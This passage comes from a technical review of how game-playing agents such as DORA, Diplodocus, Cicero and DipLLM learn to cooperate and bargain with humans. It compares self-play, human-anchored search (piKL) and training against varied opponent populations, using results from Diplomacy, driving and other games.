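The results from the first kind of game count against a strong version of the view. Training with familiar partners carried over to new ones when there was only one obvious way to cooperate, at least in these small games and with methods designed for cooperation. It did not carry over when agents had to choose among several reasonable deals.

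Stastny and colleagues then gave the tit-for-tat agents a list of acceptable norms. If a partner seemed to be following another norm on the list, the agent picked again instead of punishing. Coordination then failed only if the two agents' lists had no norm in common. However, a flexible agent gives way to a stubborn one. For example, an agent that accepts either the largest total or greater equality ends up with equality if its partner accepts nothing else. This gives an agent's owner a reason to keep the list short, although two agents with short lists may fail to agree. The agents also knew each other's payoffs, which negotiators usually don't.

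### DipNet's self-play version

DipNet, the first neural-network agent for Diplomacy, gave an early sign that self-play could erode cooperation. Paquette and colleagues trained one version to imitate people, then trained a second version from it by self-play. Half of the second version's reward came from gaining and losing supply centres during the game, and half from the final result.

The self-play version still did well among human-like agents. Against six copies of the imitation version, it won 14.0 per cent of games outright and finished with the most centres in another 3.5 per cent. That total is slightly above the one game in seven that an equally strong agent would win or lead. A single imitation agent against six copies of the self-play version won 6.2 per cent and led in 0.3 per cent. There was no significant difference in skill in a tournament with mixed groups of agents.

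The two versions cooperated differently, though. Paquette and colleagues counted a support order for another power's unit as effective if the attack or defence would have failed without it. After self-play, the share of all support orders that went to other powers rose from 7.4 to 9.1 per cent, but the share of these that were effective fell from 10.2 to 5.3 per cent. Effective support for other powers therefore fell by about a third as a share of all support orders.

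Every seat in these games belonged to the same version of the agent, so the copies had become worse at helping each other. This is evidence that self-play weakened what DipNet had learned from people, but not that the copies developed a private convention. In a later paper, Bakhtin and colleagues described the self-play version as weaker when it played among imitation agents, but Paquette and colleagues' published win rates don't show this. Self-play after training on human games had not yet made DipNet incompatible with human-like players.

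### How DORA learns

Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA from scratch, so it had no human conventions to preserve. Its two neural networks began with random settings. The value network estimates how well each player will eventually do from a given position, and the proposal network generates combinations of orders likely to be worth considering.

On each turn of a training game, DORA draws 250 combinations of orders for each player from the proposal network and keeps up to 50 of the most likely. It then treats the turn as a small game in which each player picks one combination from their list, and the payoffs are the value network's estimates for the resulting position. DORA runs 256 rounds of regret matching to find an approximate equilibrium, and usually plays its own strategy from that equilibrium. One time in ten, and more often in the opening, it plays a random combination from its list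 instead.

The result of this search trains both networks. The proposal network learns to predict which orders the equilibrium favours. The rule behind the value network's training is

V(s) ← (1 − α)V(s) + α[r(s) + γ Σ σ(a′)V(f(s, a′))]

where V(s) is the estimated value of position s, r(s) is any reward received there, and f(s, a′) is the position that follows if the players choose the joint orders a′. The equilibrium gives those orders probability σ(a′), and the sum runs over all combinations of the players' candidate orders. The number α sets how far the estimate moves in one step, and γ sets how much later rewards count. In effect, each position's value moves towards the average value of the positions that follow it. Over many games, this carries information from final results back to earlier positions.

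The average in this rule assumes that all players choose as DORA's own search would, so a position's value depends on everyone continuing to play like DORA. If an alliance works well between copies of DORA, DORA will rate a position that depends on it highly, even if no human player would join that alliance.

The search also has a weakness, because it can only consider orders on its lists. In one two-player game, DORA, playing France, had an army in Tyrolia, next to Austria's supply centres. Austria had more than 4 million possible combinations of orders, and exactly two would dislodge the army. Neither was on the list, so DORA rated its position as strong. Human players soon found the winning orders.

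DORA looks for such moves with a method based on double oracle, which gives the agent its name. After finding an equilibrium among the listed orders, it generates 1,000 alternatives for one player and tests them against what it expects the other players to do. If the best alternative is a large enough improvement, DORA adds it to the list and solves the small game again. It goes through the players up to six times per turn in training and up to 16 times in real games. In real games, it also generates 10,000 alternatives instead of 1,000.

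Completely random alternatives would rarely be any good, so DORA starts with a combination that the equilibrium already favours and changes only the orders of the player's units around one place on the map. In tests on the two-player game, agents trained with this method reached an Elo rating of 1,023, compared with 956 for agents that tried completely random alternatives and 927 for agents that tried none.

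### From two players to seven

In the two-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues proved that an exact version of the algorithm converges to an equilibrium if it considers every legal order and visits every position often enough. DORA only approximates this version, but it still did very well against five leading players, ranked between 1st and 29th on a popular Diplomacy website. They played 26 official games against it and could practise as much as they liked beforehand. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 87 per cent over both sides.

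The score of 78 per cent is corrected for luck. DORA draws its orders at random from a mixture, so a draw can turn out well or badly by chance. Once the opponent's orders were known, the researchers compared the value of DORA's draw with the average value of the mixture and subtracted the difference from the final result.

For the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues used a smaller network to save time and trained at first without double oracle. They compared DORA with two agents that had first learned from human games. SearchBot, from Gray and colleagues' work on equilibrium search, searched one turn ahead during play. The other agent trained further by self-play with DORA's value-learning method. In its most successful version, a fixed model of human play proposed the orders throughout training, and the researchers stopped training early.

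The one-versus-six scores were as follows, in per cent:

| Lone agent | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six human-initialised agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| DORA | 11.0 | – | 2.2 |
| Human-initialised agent | 36.3 | 3.2 | – |

DORA and SearchBot each score less than an equal share, 14.3 per cent, against six copies of the other, which plays differently. DORA scores 11.0 per cent among SearchBots, and SearchBot does very badly among DORAs, which it shouldn't if DORA were simply the weaker player. The human-initialised agent does much better among SearchBots than SearchBot itself does, yet it too almost always fails among DORAs. Its newer network doesn't explain its success among SearchBots, because a SearchBot that the researchers retrained with the same type of network scored only 13.9 per cent among the originals.

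Comparing two separate runs of DORA gives even better evidence, because both used the same method and no human data, and differed only in the random numbers used in training. One run scored 7.5 per cent among six copies of the other, which scored 3.2 per cent in the reverse test. If one run had simply learned to play better, it should have scored above 14.3 per cent among copies of the weaker one, but neither did. Similarly, two runs in the invented support game can each play perfectly with their own copies and fail with each other's.

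The one-versus-six test is especially hard for the lone agent because its six opponents can all cooperate with one another. DORA could also beat weaker opponents it had not trained with. Against six copies of the imitation version of DipNet, it scored 22.8 per cent, well above an equal share. SearchBot, which had learned from people, scored 49.4 per cent against the same opponents, more than twice as much.

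### Would more exploration or computing power have closed the gap?

DORA may have needed more training rather than different partners. Seven-player games take four to five times as long as two-player ones, and each search needs more computation. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained an agent from scratch for 300,000 updates without double oracle. It scored only 3.5 per cent among SearchBots, then 8.0 per cent after 60,000 more updates with double oracle. Some of this gain may have come from the extra training, but at least part of the initial low score reflected a lack of skill. DORA itself had 600,000 updates, and there is no clear sign that it had reached its limit.

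Agents that started from human play, by contrast, scored lower as self-play continued. The best of them scored 36.3 per cent among SearchBots after 50,000 updates, 34.3 per cent after 100,000 and 28.4 per cent after 300,000. Its score among DipNets also fell, from 45.6 to 35.9 per cent. When the researchers let self-play change the orders that the agent considered during training, its score among SearchBots was only 20.5 per cent after 100,000 updates and 18.6 per cent after 300,000, although this last drop is small enough to be chance.

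These results suggest that self-play has two opposing effects on how well an agent plays with strangers. It improves the agent's general skill, but it also moves the agent away from the conventions that other players use. An agent that starts from scratch has a lot of skill to gain and no human conventions to lose, so its score rises. If the agent starts from human play, it already has some skill and follows those conventions, so after a while more self-play lowers its score.

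More computing power should make an agent more skilled, but it doesn't help the agent choose a convention. In the invented support game, an agent that always attacks in the north already plays perfectly with its copies, and further search won't reveal that its next partner prefers the south. Computing power alone would close the gap in Diplomacy only if every run arrived at a compatible way of playing and people played compatibly too, and the theory gives no reason to expect either.

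In follow-up work a year later, Bakhtin and colleagues argued more firmly that self-play alone can't guarantee good results with people in games that involve cooperation, even with infinite computing power and memory, because people use only a small part of a huge range of possible conventions. When they retrained DORA, it moved further from human play as training went on, and so did an agent that started from human games but had nothing to keep it close to them. In mixed groups drawn mainly from agents that had learned from human games, DORA averaged 13 per cent, the agent that started from human games averaged 15 per cent, and the version with fixed human proposals averaged 20 per cent. All three used the same network design, so differences in network size can't explain the ranking.

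DORA had other problems besides incompatible conventions. It also averaged 13 per cent in games against people, and three expert players reviewed some of those games without knowing which agent was playing. One found easily avoidable blunders even when DORA was not trying to cooperate with anyone, and another criticised its openings and defence. More training might well correct such mistakes. But one expert also noticed that DORA, playing Turkey, repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack, and that it made no allowance for players who wanted revenge. Playing against copies of itself would have given it little reason to learn about revenge, however long it trained.

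A direct test would be to train several DORAs for increasing lengths of time and check whether each one's score among copies of the others rises towards 14.3 per cent. Bakhtin and colleagues compared only one pair of runs, which can't show such a trend. Even if the scores rose, the agents might have converged on a way of playing that people don't use.

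## The view that self-play must be tied to human behaviour

If people use only a small fraction of the conventions that would work, training can keep an agent close to the ones people use as it improves, rather than leave it to find them. Researchers who take this view use self-play to make agents stronger, but penalize them for straying from a model of human play. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow the drivers' existing custom even if self-play has found another solution that works equally well.

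Copying people is not enough either, because in games that need a lot of planning, an imitation policy tends to play worse than the people it learned from. The strongest version of the chess program Maia imitates players rated 1900 to 1999, but it plays clearly below their level in all but the fastest games. The agent therefore needs search or self-play to play well, as well as imitation to learn human conventions.

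### How piKL works

Jacob and colleagues' method, piKL, changes what each player in the calculation maximises. Instead of the expected payoff alone, player i maximises

uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

where uᵢ is the expected payoff, πᵢ is the player's strategy, π₋ᵢ is everyone else's, and τᵢ is an imitation policy called the anchor. The number λ sets the price of departing from the anchor.

The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. To calculate it, we divide the player's probability for each action by the anchor's, take the natural logarithm, and average the results, weighting each action by how often the player chooses it. The divergence is zero if the two policies match, and it grows as the player puts more probability on actions that people rarely choose. A player who always picks an action that people choose 10 per cent of the time has a divergence of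 about 2.3, or about 4.6 if people choose it 1 per cent of the time.

In Diplomacy, the method works as follows on each turn:

1. A network trained on human games proposes up to 30 likely combinations of orders for each player.
2. Each player draws one combination at random from their current strategy.
3. For every combination on a player's list, the algorithm estimates what it would have earned against the orders the others drew. It keeps a running average of these estimates, Q(a).
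4. Each player's strategy is updated, and the process repeats from step 2.

Bakhtin and colleagues write the update in step 4 as

π(a) ∝ exp[(Q(a) + λ ln τ(a)) / (κ + λ)]

where ∝ means that the results are scaled to add up to 1. The number κ shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. It keeps the early strategies from swinging too far when Q(a) still rests on only a few draws. Once κ is negligible, the rule becomes

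π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

So the player starts from the human probability of each action and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the action's payoff.

### One decision at a high and a low λ

Suppose France can attack in the north or the south, and people in this position attack in the north 90 per cent of the time. Given what the other players are likely to do, France would average 0.2 of the points by attacking in the north and 0.3 by attacking in the south.

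With λ = 0.1, the north gets a weight of 0.9 × exp(2), or about 6.65, and the south gets 0.1 × exp(3), or about 2.01. France therefore attacks in the south 23 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for human players. With λ = 0.01, the payoff difference multiplies the odds of a southern attack by exp(10), or about 22,000. This far outweighs the nine-to-one human preference for the north, so France attacks in the south more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The two attacks are equally likely when λ is about 0.046.

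This example holds the other players' behaviour fixed, but the anchor can also affect which convention they all settle on. In the earlier support game, France and Italy each score 1 point if they choose the same direction. If both start at even odds and share an anchor that favours the north, the anchor makes each more likely to choose north, which gives the other more reason to do the same.

A weak anchor can't reliably bring the players back from the south, though, because once both attack there, either would lose almost the whole point by switching alone. With λ = 0.1, each attacks in the north only about 0.04 per cent of the time. With λ = 1, the southern convention is no longer stable. A weak anchor therefore works best if learning also starts near human play.

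Jacob and colleagues prove two results about this trade-off. In the long run, the average strategy's divergence from the anchor is at most D/λ, where D is an upper bound on the player's reward. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategies also approach an equilibrium, with an error bound that grows with λ. The first bound can be loose. If rewards can't exceed 1 and λ is 0.1, the bound is 10, so a player could still always choose an action that people choose once in 22,000 times.

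The experiments are more encouraging. In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used a standard search method with a similar penalty built in. The search improved how accurately the strongest Maia model predicted human chess moves, from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent, and how accurately their own Go model did so, from 57.8 to 58.5 per cent. With some settings, the search both improved prediction and won more than 90 per cent of games against the imitation model without search.

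In Diplomacy, piKL with λ = 0.1 predicted human orders about as well as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as much when playing against six copies of that policy. With λ = 0.001, it was slightly better than search without an anchor at both predicting human orders and scoring points. DORA predicted only 29.1 per cent of human orders. But at this stage piKL was only a method for search during play, and Jacob and colleagues left open how it would work with self-play training.

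### From one λ to a population of opponents

With a single λ, every player is equally attached to human habits. Bakhtin and colleagues replaced it with a range of values in a method they call DiL-piKL. In each round of the calculation, each player draws a λ at random and uses it to choose an action. Each value represents one of the opponent types described earlier, and players with a high λ keep close to ordinary human play.

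Suppose France is equally likely to have a λ of 0.1 or 0.01. Averaged over the two types, it attacks in the south about 62 per cent of the time, and the other players plan for that. But the agent playing France uses a low λ, so it attacks in the south almost every time. In the calculation, the other players don't know this.

By choosing one λ for the other players and another for itself, the agent can cover several familiar strategies:

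| λ assumed for the population | The agent's own λ | Resulting strategy |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Imitation of people |
| High | Low | Best response to imitation |
| Low | Low | Equilibrium |
| A mixture | Low | Strong play among people of varied types |

During play, Bakhtin and colleagues used four equally likely values from 0.0001 to 0.1 for the population and 0.0001 for the agent. On the first turn they used higher values, including 0.01 for the agent, to make its openings more varied and more human.

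With λ = 0.0001, the penalty barely restrains the agent. An advantage of 0.001 in expected score outweighs a human preference of 22,000 to one. The anchor therefore affects the agent mainly through the behaviour it predicts for others and the orders the agent considers. The view is less restrictive than it first appears, because an agent can depart from human habits as long as it expects other players to keep to them.

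*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applies a similar idea to Hanabi, a cooperative card game. It uses a range of λ values to model people of different skill levels, then trains an agent to respond well to them. It also keeps that agent near the imitation policy during training.

### Diplodocus

Bakhtin and colleagues used DiL-piKL to train two agents for Diplomacy without messages, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High. They kept most of DORA's self-play method but replaced its equilibrium search with DiL-piKL. Both neural networks started from human imitation, and the anchor stayed fixed throughout training. Diplodocus-Low trained with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High trained with 0.01 and 0.1.

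This also changes how the agent values positions. It assumes that the players will play the rest of the game reasonably well and in a fairly human way, so it places less value on an alliance that only its copies would honour.

The researchers compared these agents with DORA and with BRBot, which they trained as an approximate best response to the imitation policy. They first placed each agent in games with a mixed population of other agents, then in a tournament with people. Average scores were as follows, in per cent:

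| Agent | Among other agents | Among people | Rank in the tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28 | 27 | 1st |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29 | 26 | 3rd |
| BRBot | 18 | 23 | 6th |
| DORA | 13 | 13 | 32nd |

The standard errors were about 1 percentage point among agents and 3 to 4 among people. The ranks cover the 43 participants who played at least five games. They come from Elo ratings, which adjust for the strength of the opponents and the power each player was assigned.

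The test among agents probably favoured Diplodocus, because five of the eight agents in the basic population also planned with DiL-piKL. The tournament was a more independent test. In total, 62 people took part in 200 games, each with six people and one agent, and each of the four agents played 50 games. The players knew that one of their opponents was an agent, but not which one, and the organisers paid them by the hour to discourage collusion.

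Diplodocus-High led DORA by 14 percentage points, nearly three times the standard error of the difference, which is good evidence that human data helped. It led BRBot by only 4 points, less than one standard error. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the tournament alone does not clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot, or show that Diplodocus is better than the best people. The highest-ranked person averaged 25 per cent, but over only 13 games.

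The three experts who reviewed DORA's games also judged the other agents. Each chose one of the Diplodocus agents as the strongest and one as the agent they would most like to work with. But they disagreed about Diplodocus-Low, which one called "exceptional" and another called "very weak". One expert noticed that when a player declined an alliance, Diplodocus-High often kept proposing it instead of looking for a different partner. Having a good model of people in general did not make the agent good at adjusting to individual players.

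### Why the best response to imitation did less well

BRBot trained in games where one player pursued points with no penalty and the others followed the imitation policy. If people behaved exactly like that policy, a perfect best response to it would be the ideal strategy. But the imitation policy makes more serious mistakes than people do, and BRBot learned to rely on those mistakes.

As an invented example, suppose an attack gains 0.1 of the points if the defender leaves a province open and loses 0.02 otherwise. If the imitation policy leaves the province open 20 per cent of the time, the attack gains 0.004 on average. If real players leave it open only 2 per cent of the time, the attack loses about 0.018. A best response to a model with a small error can therefore include attacks that lose points against real players. DiL-piKL makes serious mistakes less likely in the opponents it models,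 because even a fairly high λ gives some weight to payoffs.

The same problem affects how an agent values positions. Late in a game, players may need to hold a precise defensive line to stop a rival from winning, and an agent that assumes its opponents will blunder can't judge such a position correctly. Two of the experts thought BRBot cooperated poorly and offered other players support that made little sense. The third thought it signalled too eagerly, often to every other power at once, so they couldn't tell whom it preferred as an ally.

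*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* reports a similar pattern in driving. Cars trained only among recordings of human drivers caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of tests with such recordings, but in 0.8 to 1.2 per cent of tests with copies of themselves. An agent trained against a fixed model of people can perform well against that model but less well against players who react to its actions.

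Even so, BRBot scored far higher than DORA in games with people. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from learning among human-like players, and less from handling opponent types more carefully.

### How much human data the method needs

One objection is that the method requires records of human behaviour, which self-play was supposed to make unnecessary. The anchor for Diplodocus came from about 46,000 online Diplomacy games. Many kinds of negotiation have no comparable archive, because the parties keep their talks private.

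The driving experiments suggest that an anchor may need much less human data. The self-play system received +1 for reaching a destination, −1 for colliding or leaving the road, and a penalty for diverging from an imitation policy. When that policy was trained on 30 minutes of human driving, the share of tests in which the car caused a collision fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per cent. Three hours of data lowered it only slightly further, to 0.6 per cent. *SPACeR* (2025) takes the same general approach but uses a much larger pretrained model of human driving as its anchor.

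With 30 minutes of human data, the car had fewer collisions but left the road more often, so its success rate barely changed. It reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in 96.8 per cent of tests, compared with 96.7 per cent without human data. With only 10 minutes of data, the success rate fell to 94.1 per cent. Human data most clearly changed how the cars drove. They kept a greater distance, gave way at junctions and took an average of 64 time steps to finish instead of 38.

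The tests also used nine-second scenes with recorded road users, who could not react to the car. Collisions are bad under any driving convention, so a car can learn much of what it needs to know from a simple reward. In a negotiation, an agent doesn't learn from the reward which offers other people will find insulting or what they will regard as a promise. The agent may need far more examples to learn this, and 30 minutes of driving is a poor basis for estimating how many.

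### Which people the agent imitates

An anchor reflects only the conventions of the people whose behaviour it was trained on. Bakhtin and colleagues trained the anchor for Diplodocus on games from the website webDiplomacy, using only moves by the top half of rated players. They recruited people for the tournament from the same website and from Diplomacy mailing lists, so the tournament tested Diplodocus largely within the community it had learned to imitate. If another community preferred the southern attack in the support game, the same anchor would push the agent towards the wrong plan.

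Self-play may help with some of this adaptation. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a driving agent to a new city by self-play in simulators built from the city's maps, without recordings of local drivers. Adapting to a new road layout this way is easier than adapting to new driving norms, because the maps show the roads but not how people drive on them.

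Varying λ doesn't fully solve the problem either, because it changes only how closely players follow one anchor. In the earlier bargaining example, 60 per cent of responders refused an offer of 1 point out of 10, and the other 40 per cent accepted. An imitation policy that couldn't tell the two groups apart would refuse 60 per cent of the time. Accepting earns more than refusing, so piKL predicts a refusal rate below 60 per cent for any finite λ, unless refusing leads to higher earnings later. No mixture of λ values can represent a responder who always refuses on principle.

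This matters most when players meet repeatedly. Someone who has refused one low offer on principle will probably refuse the next, but a model of types based only on λ can't represent that pattern. An anchor that took the player's earlier choices into account could. The problem therefore comes from describing types only by λ, and other ways of using human data might avoid it.

### When opponents know which player is the agent

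Diplodocus also relies on anonymity. It always plays with a low λ, but its planning assumes that other players see it as an ordinary member of the population. This was reasonable in the tournament, where nobody knew which player was the agent. Bakhtin and colleagues kept the players anonymous partly because people might otherwise have joined forces to eliminate the agent.

The assumption fails if the opponents know that France is the agent. In the example with two types, they would expect a southern attack almost every time, instead of preparing for one 62 per cent of the time, and could concentrate their defences in the south.

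The same issue arose with Cicero, which also plans with a form of piKL. In a demonstration video, a person who knew that their six opponents were copies of Cicero won the game. A critic argued that the person had won by exploiting the way Cicero plays.

A member of the Cicero team replied that they had not designed or evaluated it for this setting. In anonymous games with a large pool of players, people can reasonably assume that anyone might retaliate, so Cicero benefits from a reputation for tit-for-tat without having to earn it. If everyone knew which player was the agent, the researcher said, Cicero should plan as if they also knew its actual λ. It would then randomise its moves more and be less exploitable.

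This is a fair answer to the criticism, because the assumption about what others know can be adjusted. But it also implies that the agent's strength depends on being mistaken for someone else. A company's negotiating agent may have to identify itself, and regular partners would soon learn its habits even if it didn't. This advantage might also fade if such agents became common and people stopped expecting anonymous opponents to retaliate. The tournament results can't show how well the adjusted version would do among people who know they are facing it.

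### DipLLM and the role of pretraining

Language models have learned from a lot of human writing, so their pretraining might serve as the anchor. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to play Diplomacy without messages, but still used an explicit human anchor. DipNet, the earlier imitation agent, played games to supply positions. A piKL search anchored to DipNet then estimated the value of different orders, and the researchers trained the language model to match the strategy this search produced. The model chooses orders for one unit at a time, taking its earlier choices into account, so it does not have to compare every possible combination.

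In a mixed population of agents playing without search, DipLLM averaged 23.0 per cent, compared with 20.8 per cent for Cicero and 5.7 per cent for DORA. Xu and colleagues say that DipLLM needed only 1.5 per cent as much training data as Cicero, although they estimated Cicero's figure from its hardware use, and DipNet had already learned from human games. DipLLM shows that a language model can learn from the results of human-anchored search with relatively little training data. It did not learn by self-play, which Xu and colleagues suggest as a next step, and they tested it only against other agents.

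The model's results before this training suggest that pretraining was a poor substitute for the anchor. Choosing orders one unit at a time, it scored 9.9 per cent against six copies of DipNet before the training and 29.4 per cent afterwards. In one opening position, the model before this training gave little probability to the two moves that the anchored search favoured.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) also found that language models with no special training ordered their units to hold far too often, perhaps because they had seen little about Diplomacy strategy. Mistral-Small ordered 58.9 per cent of its units to hold, and more aggressive instructions reduced this to 40.8 per cent. If rewording the instructions can change a model's play this much, its pretraining has not tied it to the way people play Diplomacy.

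In ordinary bargaining, pretraining should help more, because people write about prices and compromises far more often than about Diplomacy. Liao and colleagues' self-play with GPT-3.5 had no explicit anchor to human behaviour, yet the model kept negotiating in English and improved with people. But nothing in the training ensured that either would last. In one variant, they first trained GPT-3.5 on games generated by GPT-4, then added self-play. Its average score with people rose from 4.2 to 5.8 points over two rounds, then dropped to 3.6 in the third. In that third round, its score with copies of itself fell only from 5.8 to 5.6, so the drop was barely visible in self-play.

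Newer models may start with a better grasp of both games. However, pretraining affects only where self-play begins, while piKL applies its penalty throughout. Researchers could combine the two by penalising a language model for moving away from its original version during self-play. That would preserve the habits the model learned from human text, including any that make it a weak negotiator, and the model would still need other evidence about how its actual opponents bargain.

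## The view that agents must train against varied opponents

An agent can also learn how others bargain by training against many kinds of opponents. On this view, the remedy for self-play's narrowness is to vary the opponents' skill, conventions and goals (varying the games is a separate idea). Most ways of varying opponents need little or no human data.

### Learning to recognise an opponent

An agent that trains against a population maximises

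J(π) = Σₖ p(k) · u(π, ρₖ)

where π is the agent's strategy, ρₖ is the strategy of opponent type k, p(k) is how often that type appears, and u is the agent's expected payoff. Self-play is the special case in which the only type is a copy of the agent. The range of λ values in DiL-piKL is also a population of this kind, although all its types share one anchor.

If the agent has a memory, this objective rewards it for working out whom it is facing. In the earlier bargaining example, 60 per cent of responders refuse any offer below 4 points out of 10, and the other 40 per cent accept an offer of 1. Suppose the agent plays several games with each responder. Without memory, it can do no better than offer 4 every time, for 6 points per game. With memory, it can offer 1 in the first game, continue with 1 if the responder accepts, and switch to 4 if not. It then averages 3.6 points in the first game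 and 7.2 in every later game. Over ten games, the average is 6.84 points per game, and this strategy scores higher than always offering 4 if there are more than three games.

The agent can learn to adapt to an opponent's type without type labels. After a history of moves h, the probability that the opponent is of type k is proportional to p(k) · P(h | k), where p(k) is the type's frequency and P(h | k) is how likely that type was to produce those moves. The agent doesn't need to calculate this explicitly, because it gets more reward when its offers depend on the history in roughly this way, and training reinforces such offers.

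The test works only if responders don't realize they are being tested. Over ten games, a responder who accepts 1 point every time earns 10. If the same responder refuses the first offer, the agent concludes that they are the tougher type and offers 4 in each of the remaining nine games, so they earn 36. The agent has to train against some responders like this to be prepared for them.

### Opponents from the agent's own past

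The easiest source of different opponents is the agent's own history. In fictitious play, a method from the 1950s, each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the mixture of everything the others have played so far. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium. Training against the mixture also makes an agent less likely to cycle through the same strategies as it adapts to its latest version, forgetting how to beat earlier ones.

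Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, adapted fictitious play to Diplomacy without messages. They started from a policy that imitated human games. In the version that follows fictitious play most closely, training works like this:

1. On each turn, the program picks one of the agent's past versions at random and draws orders for the other six players from it.
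2. It draws candidate orders for the agent, half from the human imitation policy and half from the latest version.
3. A value network estimates how good each candidate's resulting position would be, and the agent plays the best one.
4. After many games, the researchers train a new network to predict these choices, save it as another past version and start again.

All six opponents come from the same past version, so their orders fit together as they did when that version played itself.

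Anthony and colleagues compared this agent with two others. One, here called the averaging agent, is a single network that imitates the average of all its past best responses. The other responds only to its latest version, as in ordinary self-play. A win counts as one point, which survivors share equally if time runs out. The one-versus-six scores below are in per cent, with a margin of error of half a percentage point.

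| Lone agent | Among six DipNets | Among six averaging agents | Among six latest-self agents | Among six past-selves agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 26.4 | 14.4 | 7.4 | 4.5 |
| Latest self | 20.7 | 20.3 | 12.9 | 10.9 |
| Past selves | 19.4 | 22.4 | 13.8 | 12.7 |

Training against past selves gave the best results in games against the trained agents, though only slightly better than training against the latest self. Against copies of DipNet, which imitates people, it gave the worst results of the three methods. The averaging agent did best there, possibly because it kept imitating its early versions, which played more like people. All three methods also stopped improving against DipNet fairly early but kept improving against a mixture of trained agents. The agents therefore seem to have learned more from their past selves about playing one another than about playing human-like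 opponents.

When an agent in this table plays against six of its own kind, the six come from separate training runs. The agents score between 12.7 and 14.4 per cent in these games, close to an equal share, whereas two runs of DORA scored 7.5 and 3.2 per cent against each other. Training against past selves can't explain the difference, because the agent trained against its latest self also scored 12.9 per cent. The more likely reason is that every run of these agents started from the same human imitation policy and kept drawing candidates from it.

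An agent's past selves share its goals and often its habits. In the support game, if France and Italy settled on the northern attack early in training, nearly all their past selves attack in the north too. Anthony and colleagues also found that their agents remained exploitable. Some opponents won up to 48 per cent of games against six copies of one agent.

### Growing a population

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the method mentioned earlier, adds a newly trained strategy to the population in each round. To decide what to train it against, the program plays all existing strategies against one another, records the payoffs in a table, and finds an equilibrium of the game in which each player picks a strategy from the table. The new strategy is a best response to that equilibrium mixture.

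In rock-paper-scissors, if the population contains only rock, the process adds paper. The equilibrium of rock and paper is to play paper, so the process then adds scissors. Once the population contains all three, the equilibrium is an even mixture. No new strategy can beat that mixture, so the process stops with the right answer.

In the support game, PSRO stops too soon. If the population contains only the northern attack, the best response is to attack in the north, so PSRO adds nothing new and the agent never trains with a partner that attacks in the south. PSRO finds strategies that do well against the existing population, but a negotiating agent also needs to train with partners whose habits are different, even if they are no better. Filling the table takes a lot of computation, since every new strategy has to play all the others. In mixed-motive games, the designer must also choose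 which of several equilibria to train against.

Separate training runs can supply the missing conventions. Fictitious Co-Play, which researchers at DeepMind introduced in 2021, trains many self-play agents from different random starting points. It saves copies of each agent at the beginning, partway through and at the end of training, then trains a new agent to work with all the frozen copies. The partly trained copies stand in for less skilled players. In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup together, people scored higher with the new agent than with one trained only by self-play.

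If each run of the support game is equally likely to settle on north or south, ten runs will almost certainly include both. If there were ten equally likely plans, ten runs would include only six or seven of them on average. The variety between runs is also limited to what self-play can produce. In Overcooked, every partner wants the same soup delivered, and a half-trained network doesn't make the same mistakes as an inexperienced person.

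Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids arbitrary conventions instead of collecting them. The designer first lists the game's symmetries, meaning the ways to relabel it that change nothing important, such as swapping two colours in a card game. In each training game, the program relabels one copy's view at random. The agent then maximises

E_φ[u(π, φ(π))]

where φ is a random relabelling and the average runs over all of them. For example, say that two allies can choose among nine plans worth 1 point each, which differ only in name, or a tenth plan worth 0.9, and that they score only if they match. Ordinary self-play settles on one of the nine. Under Other-Play, a copy that always picks "plan 3" meets a partner for whom that name may refer to any of the nine, so it averages only 1/9 of a point. Both copies therefore learn to pick the tenth plan, and so would a stranger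 trained the same way.

This depends on the game having symmetries and on the designer knowing them. The Diplomacy map has almost no symmetries, so a northern attack is not equivalent to a southern one. Relabelling also doesn't settle disagreements about fairness, because a deal that gives the players 9 and 3 points is different from one that gives them 5 each, however the deals are labelled.

### Opponents that look for weaknesses

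A designer can train some opponents specifically to find the agent's weaknesses, rather than wait for variety to appear. AlphaStar, a program that DeepMind built for the video game StarCraft II, did this with a league of agents. Its main agents played against themselves and against past members of the league, especially those they found hard to beat. Other agents, called exploiters, trained only to defeat the current main agents or to find a weakness that the whole league shared. An exploiter didn't have to be good in general, because it only had to expose a weakness that the main agents could then correct. Running a league requires far more computation than training a single agent.

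A one-on-one StarCraft match is zero-sum, so an exploiter can lower the main agent's score only by beating it. In negotiation, an exploiter can lower the main agent's score by refusing every deal. That reveals nothing useful, because no strategy does well against an opponent that never agrees.

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage. Their example is much like the support game with a third option for Italy, attacking France, which gives both players −1 whatever France does. If Italy trains only to minimise France's score, it always attacks. France then scores −1 with either plan, so it learns nothing.

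Their remedy is to require every adversary to be rational towards some possible partner. The adversary i pursues its objective Oᵢ, such as lowering France's score, under a constraint:

maximise Oᵢ(π₁, …, πₘ) subject to πᵢ ∈ BR(π′₋ᵢ) for some π′₋ᵢ

where BR(π′₋ᵢ) is the set of best responses to the partner strategies π′₋ᵢ. Attacking France is never a best response, because Italy always has something better to do. If France always attacks in the north, the worst partner that the rule allows is an Italy that attacks in the south, which would be sensible if France did the same. As before, France can protect itself by choosing at random. If the game is repeated and France has a memory, it can do better by watching which way Italy goes.

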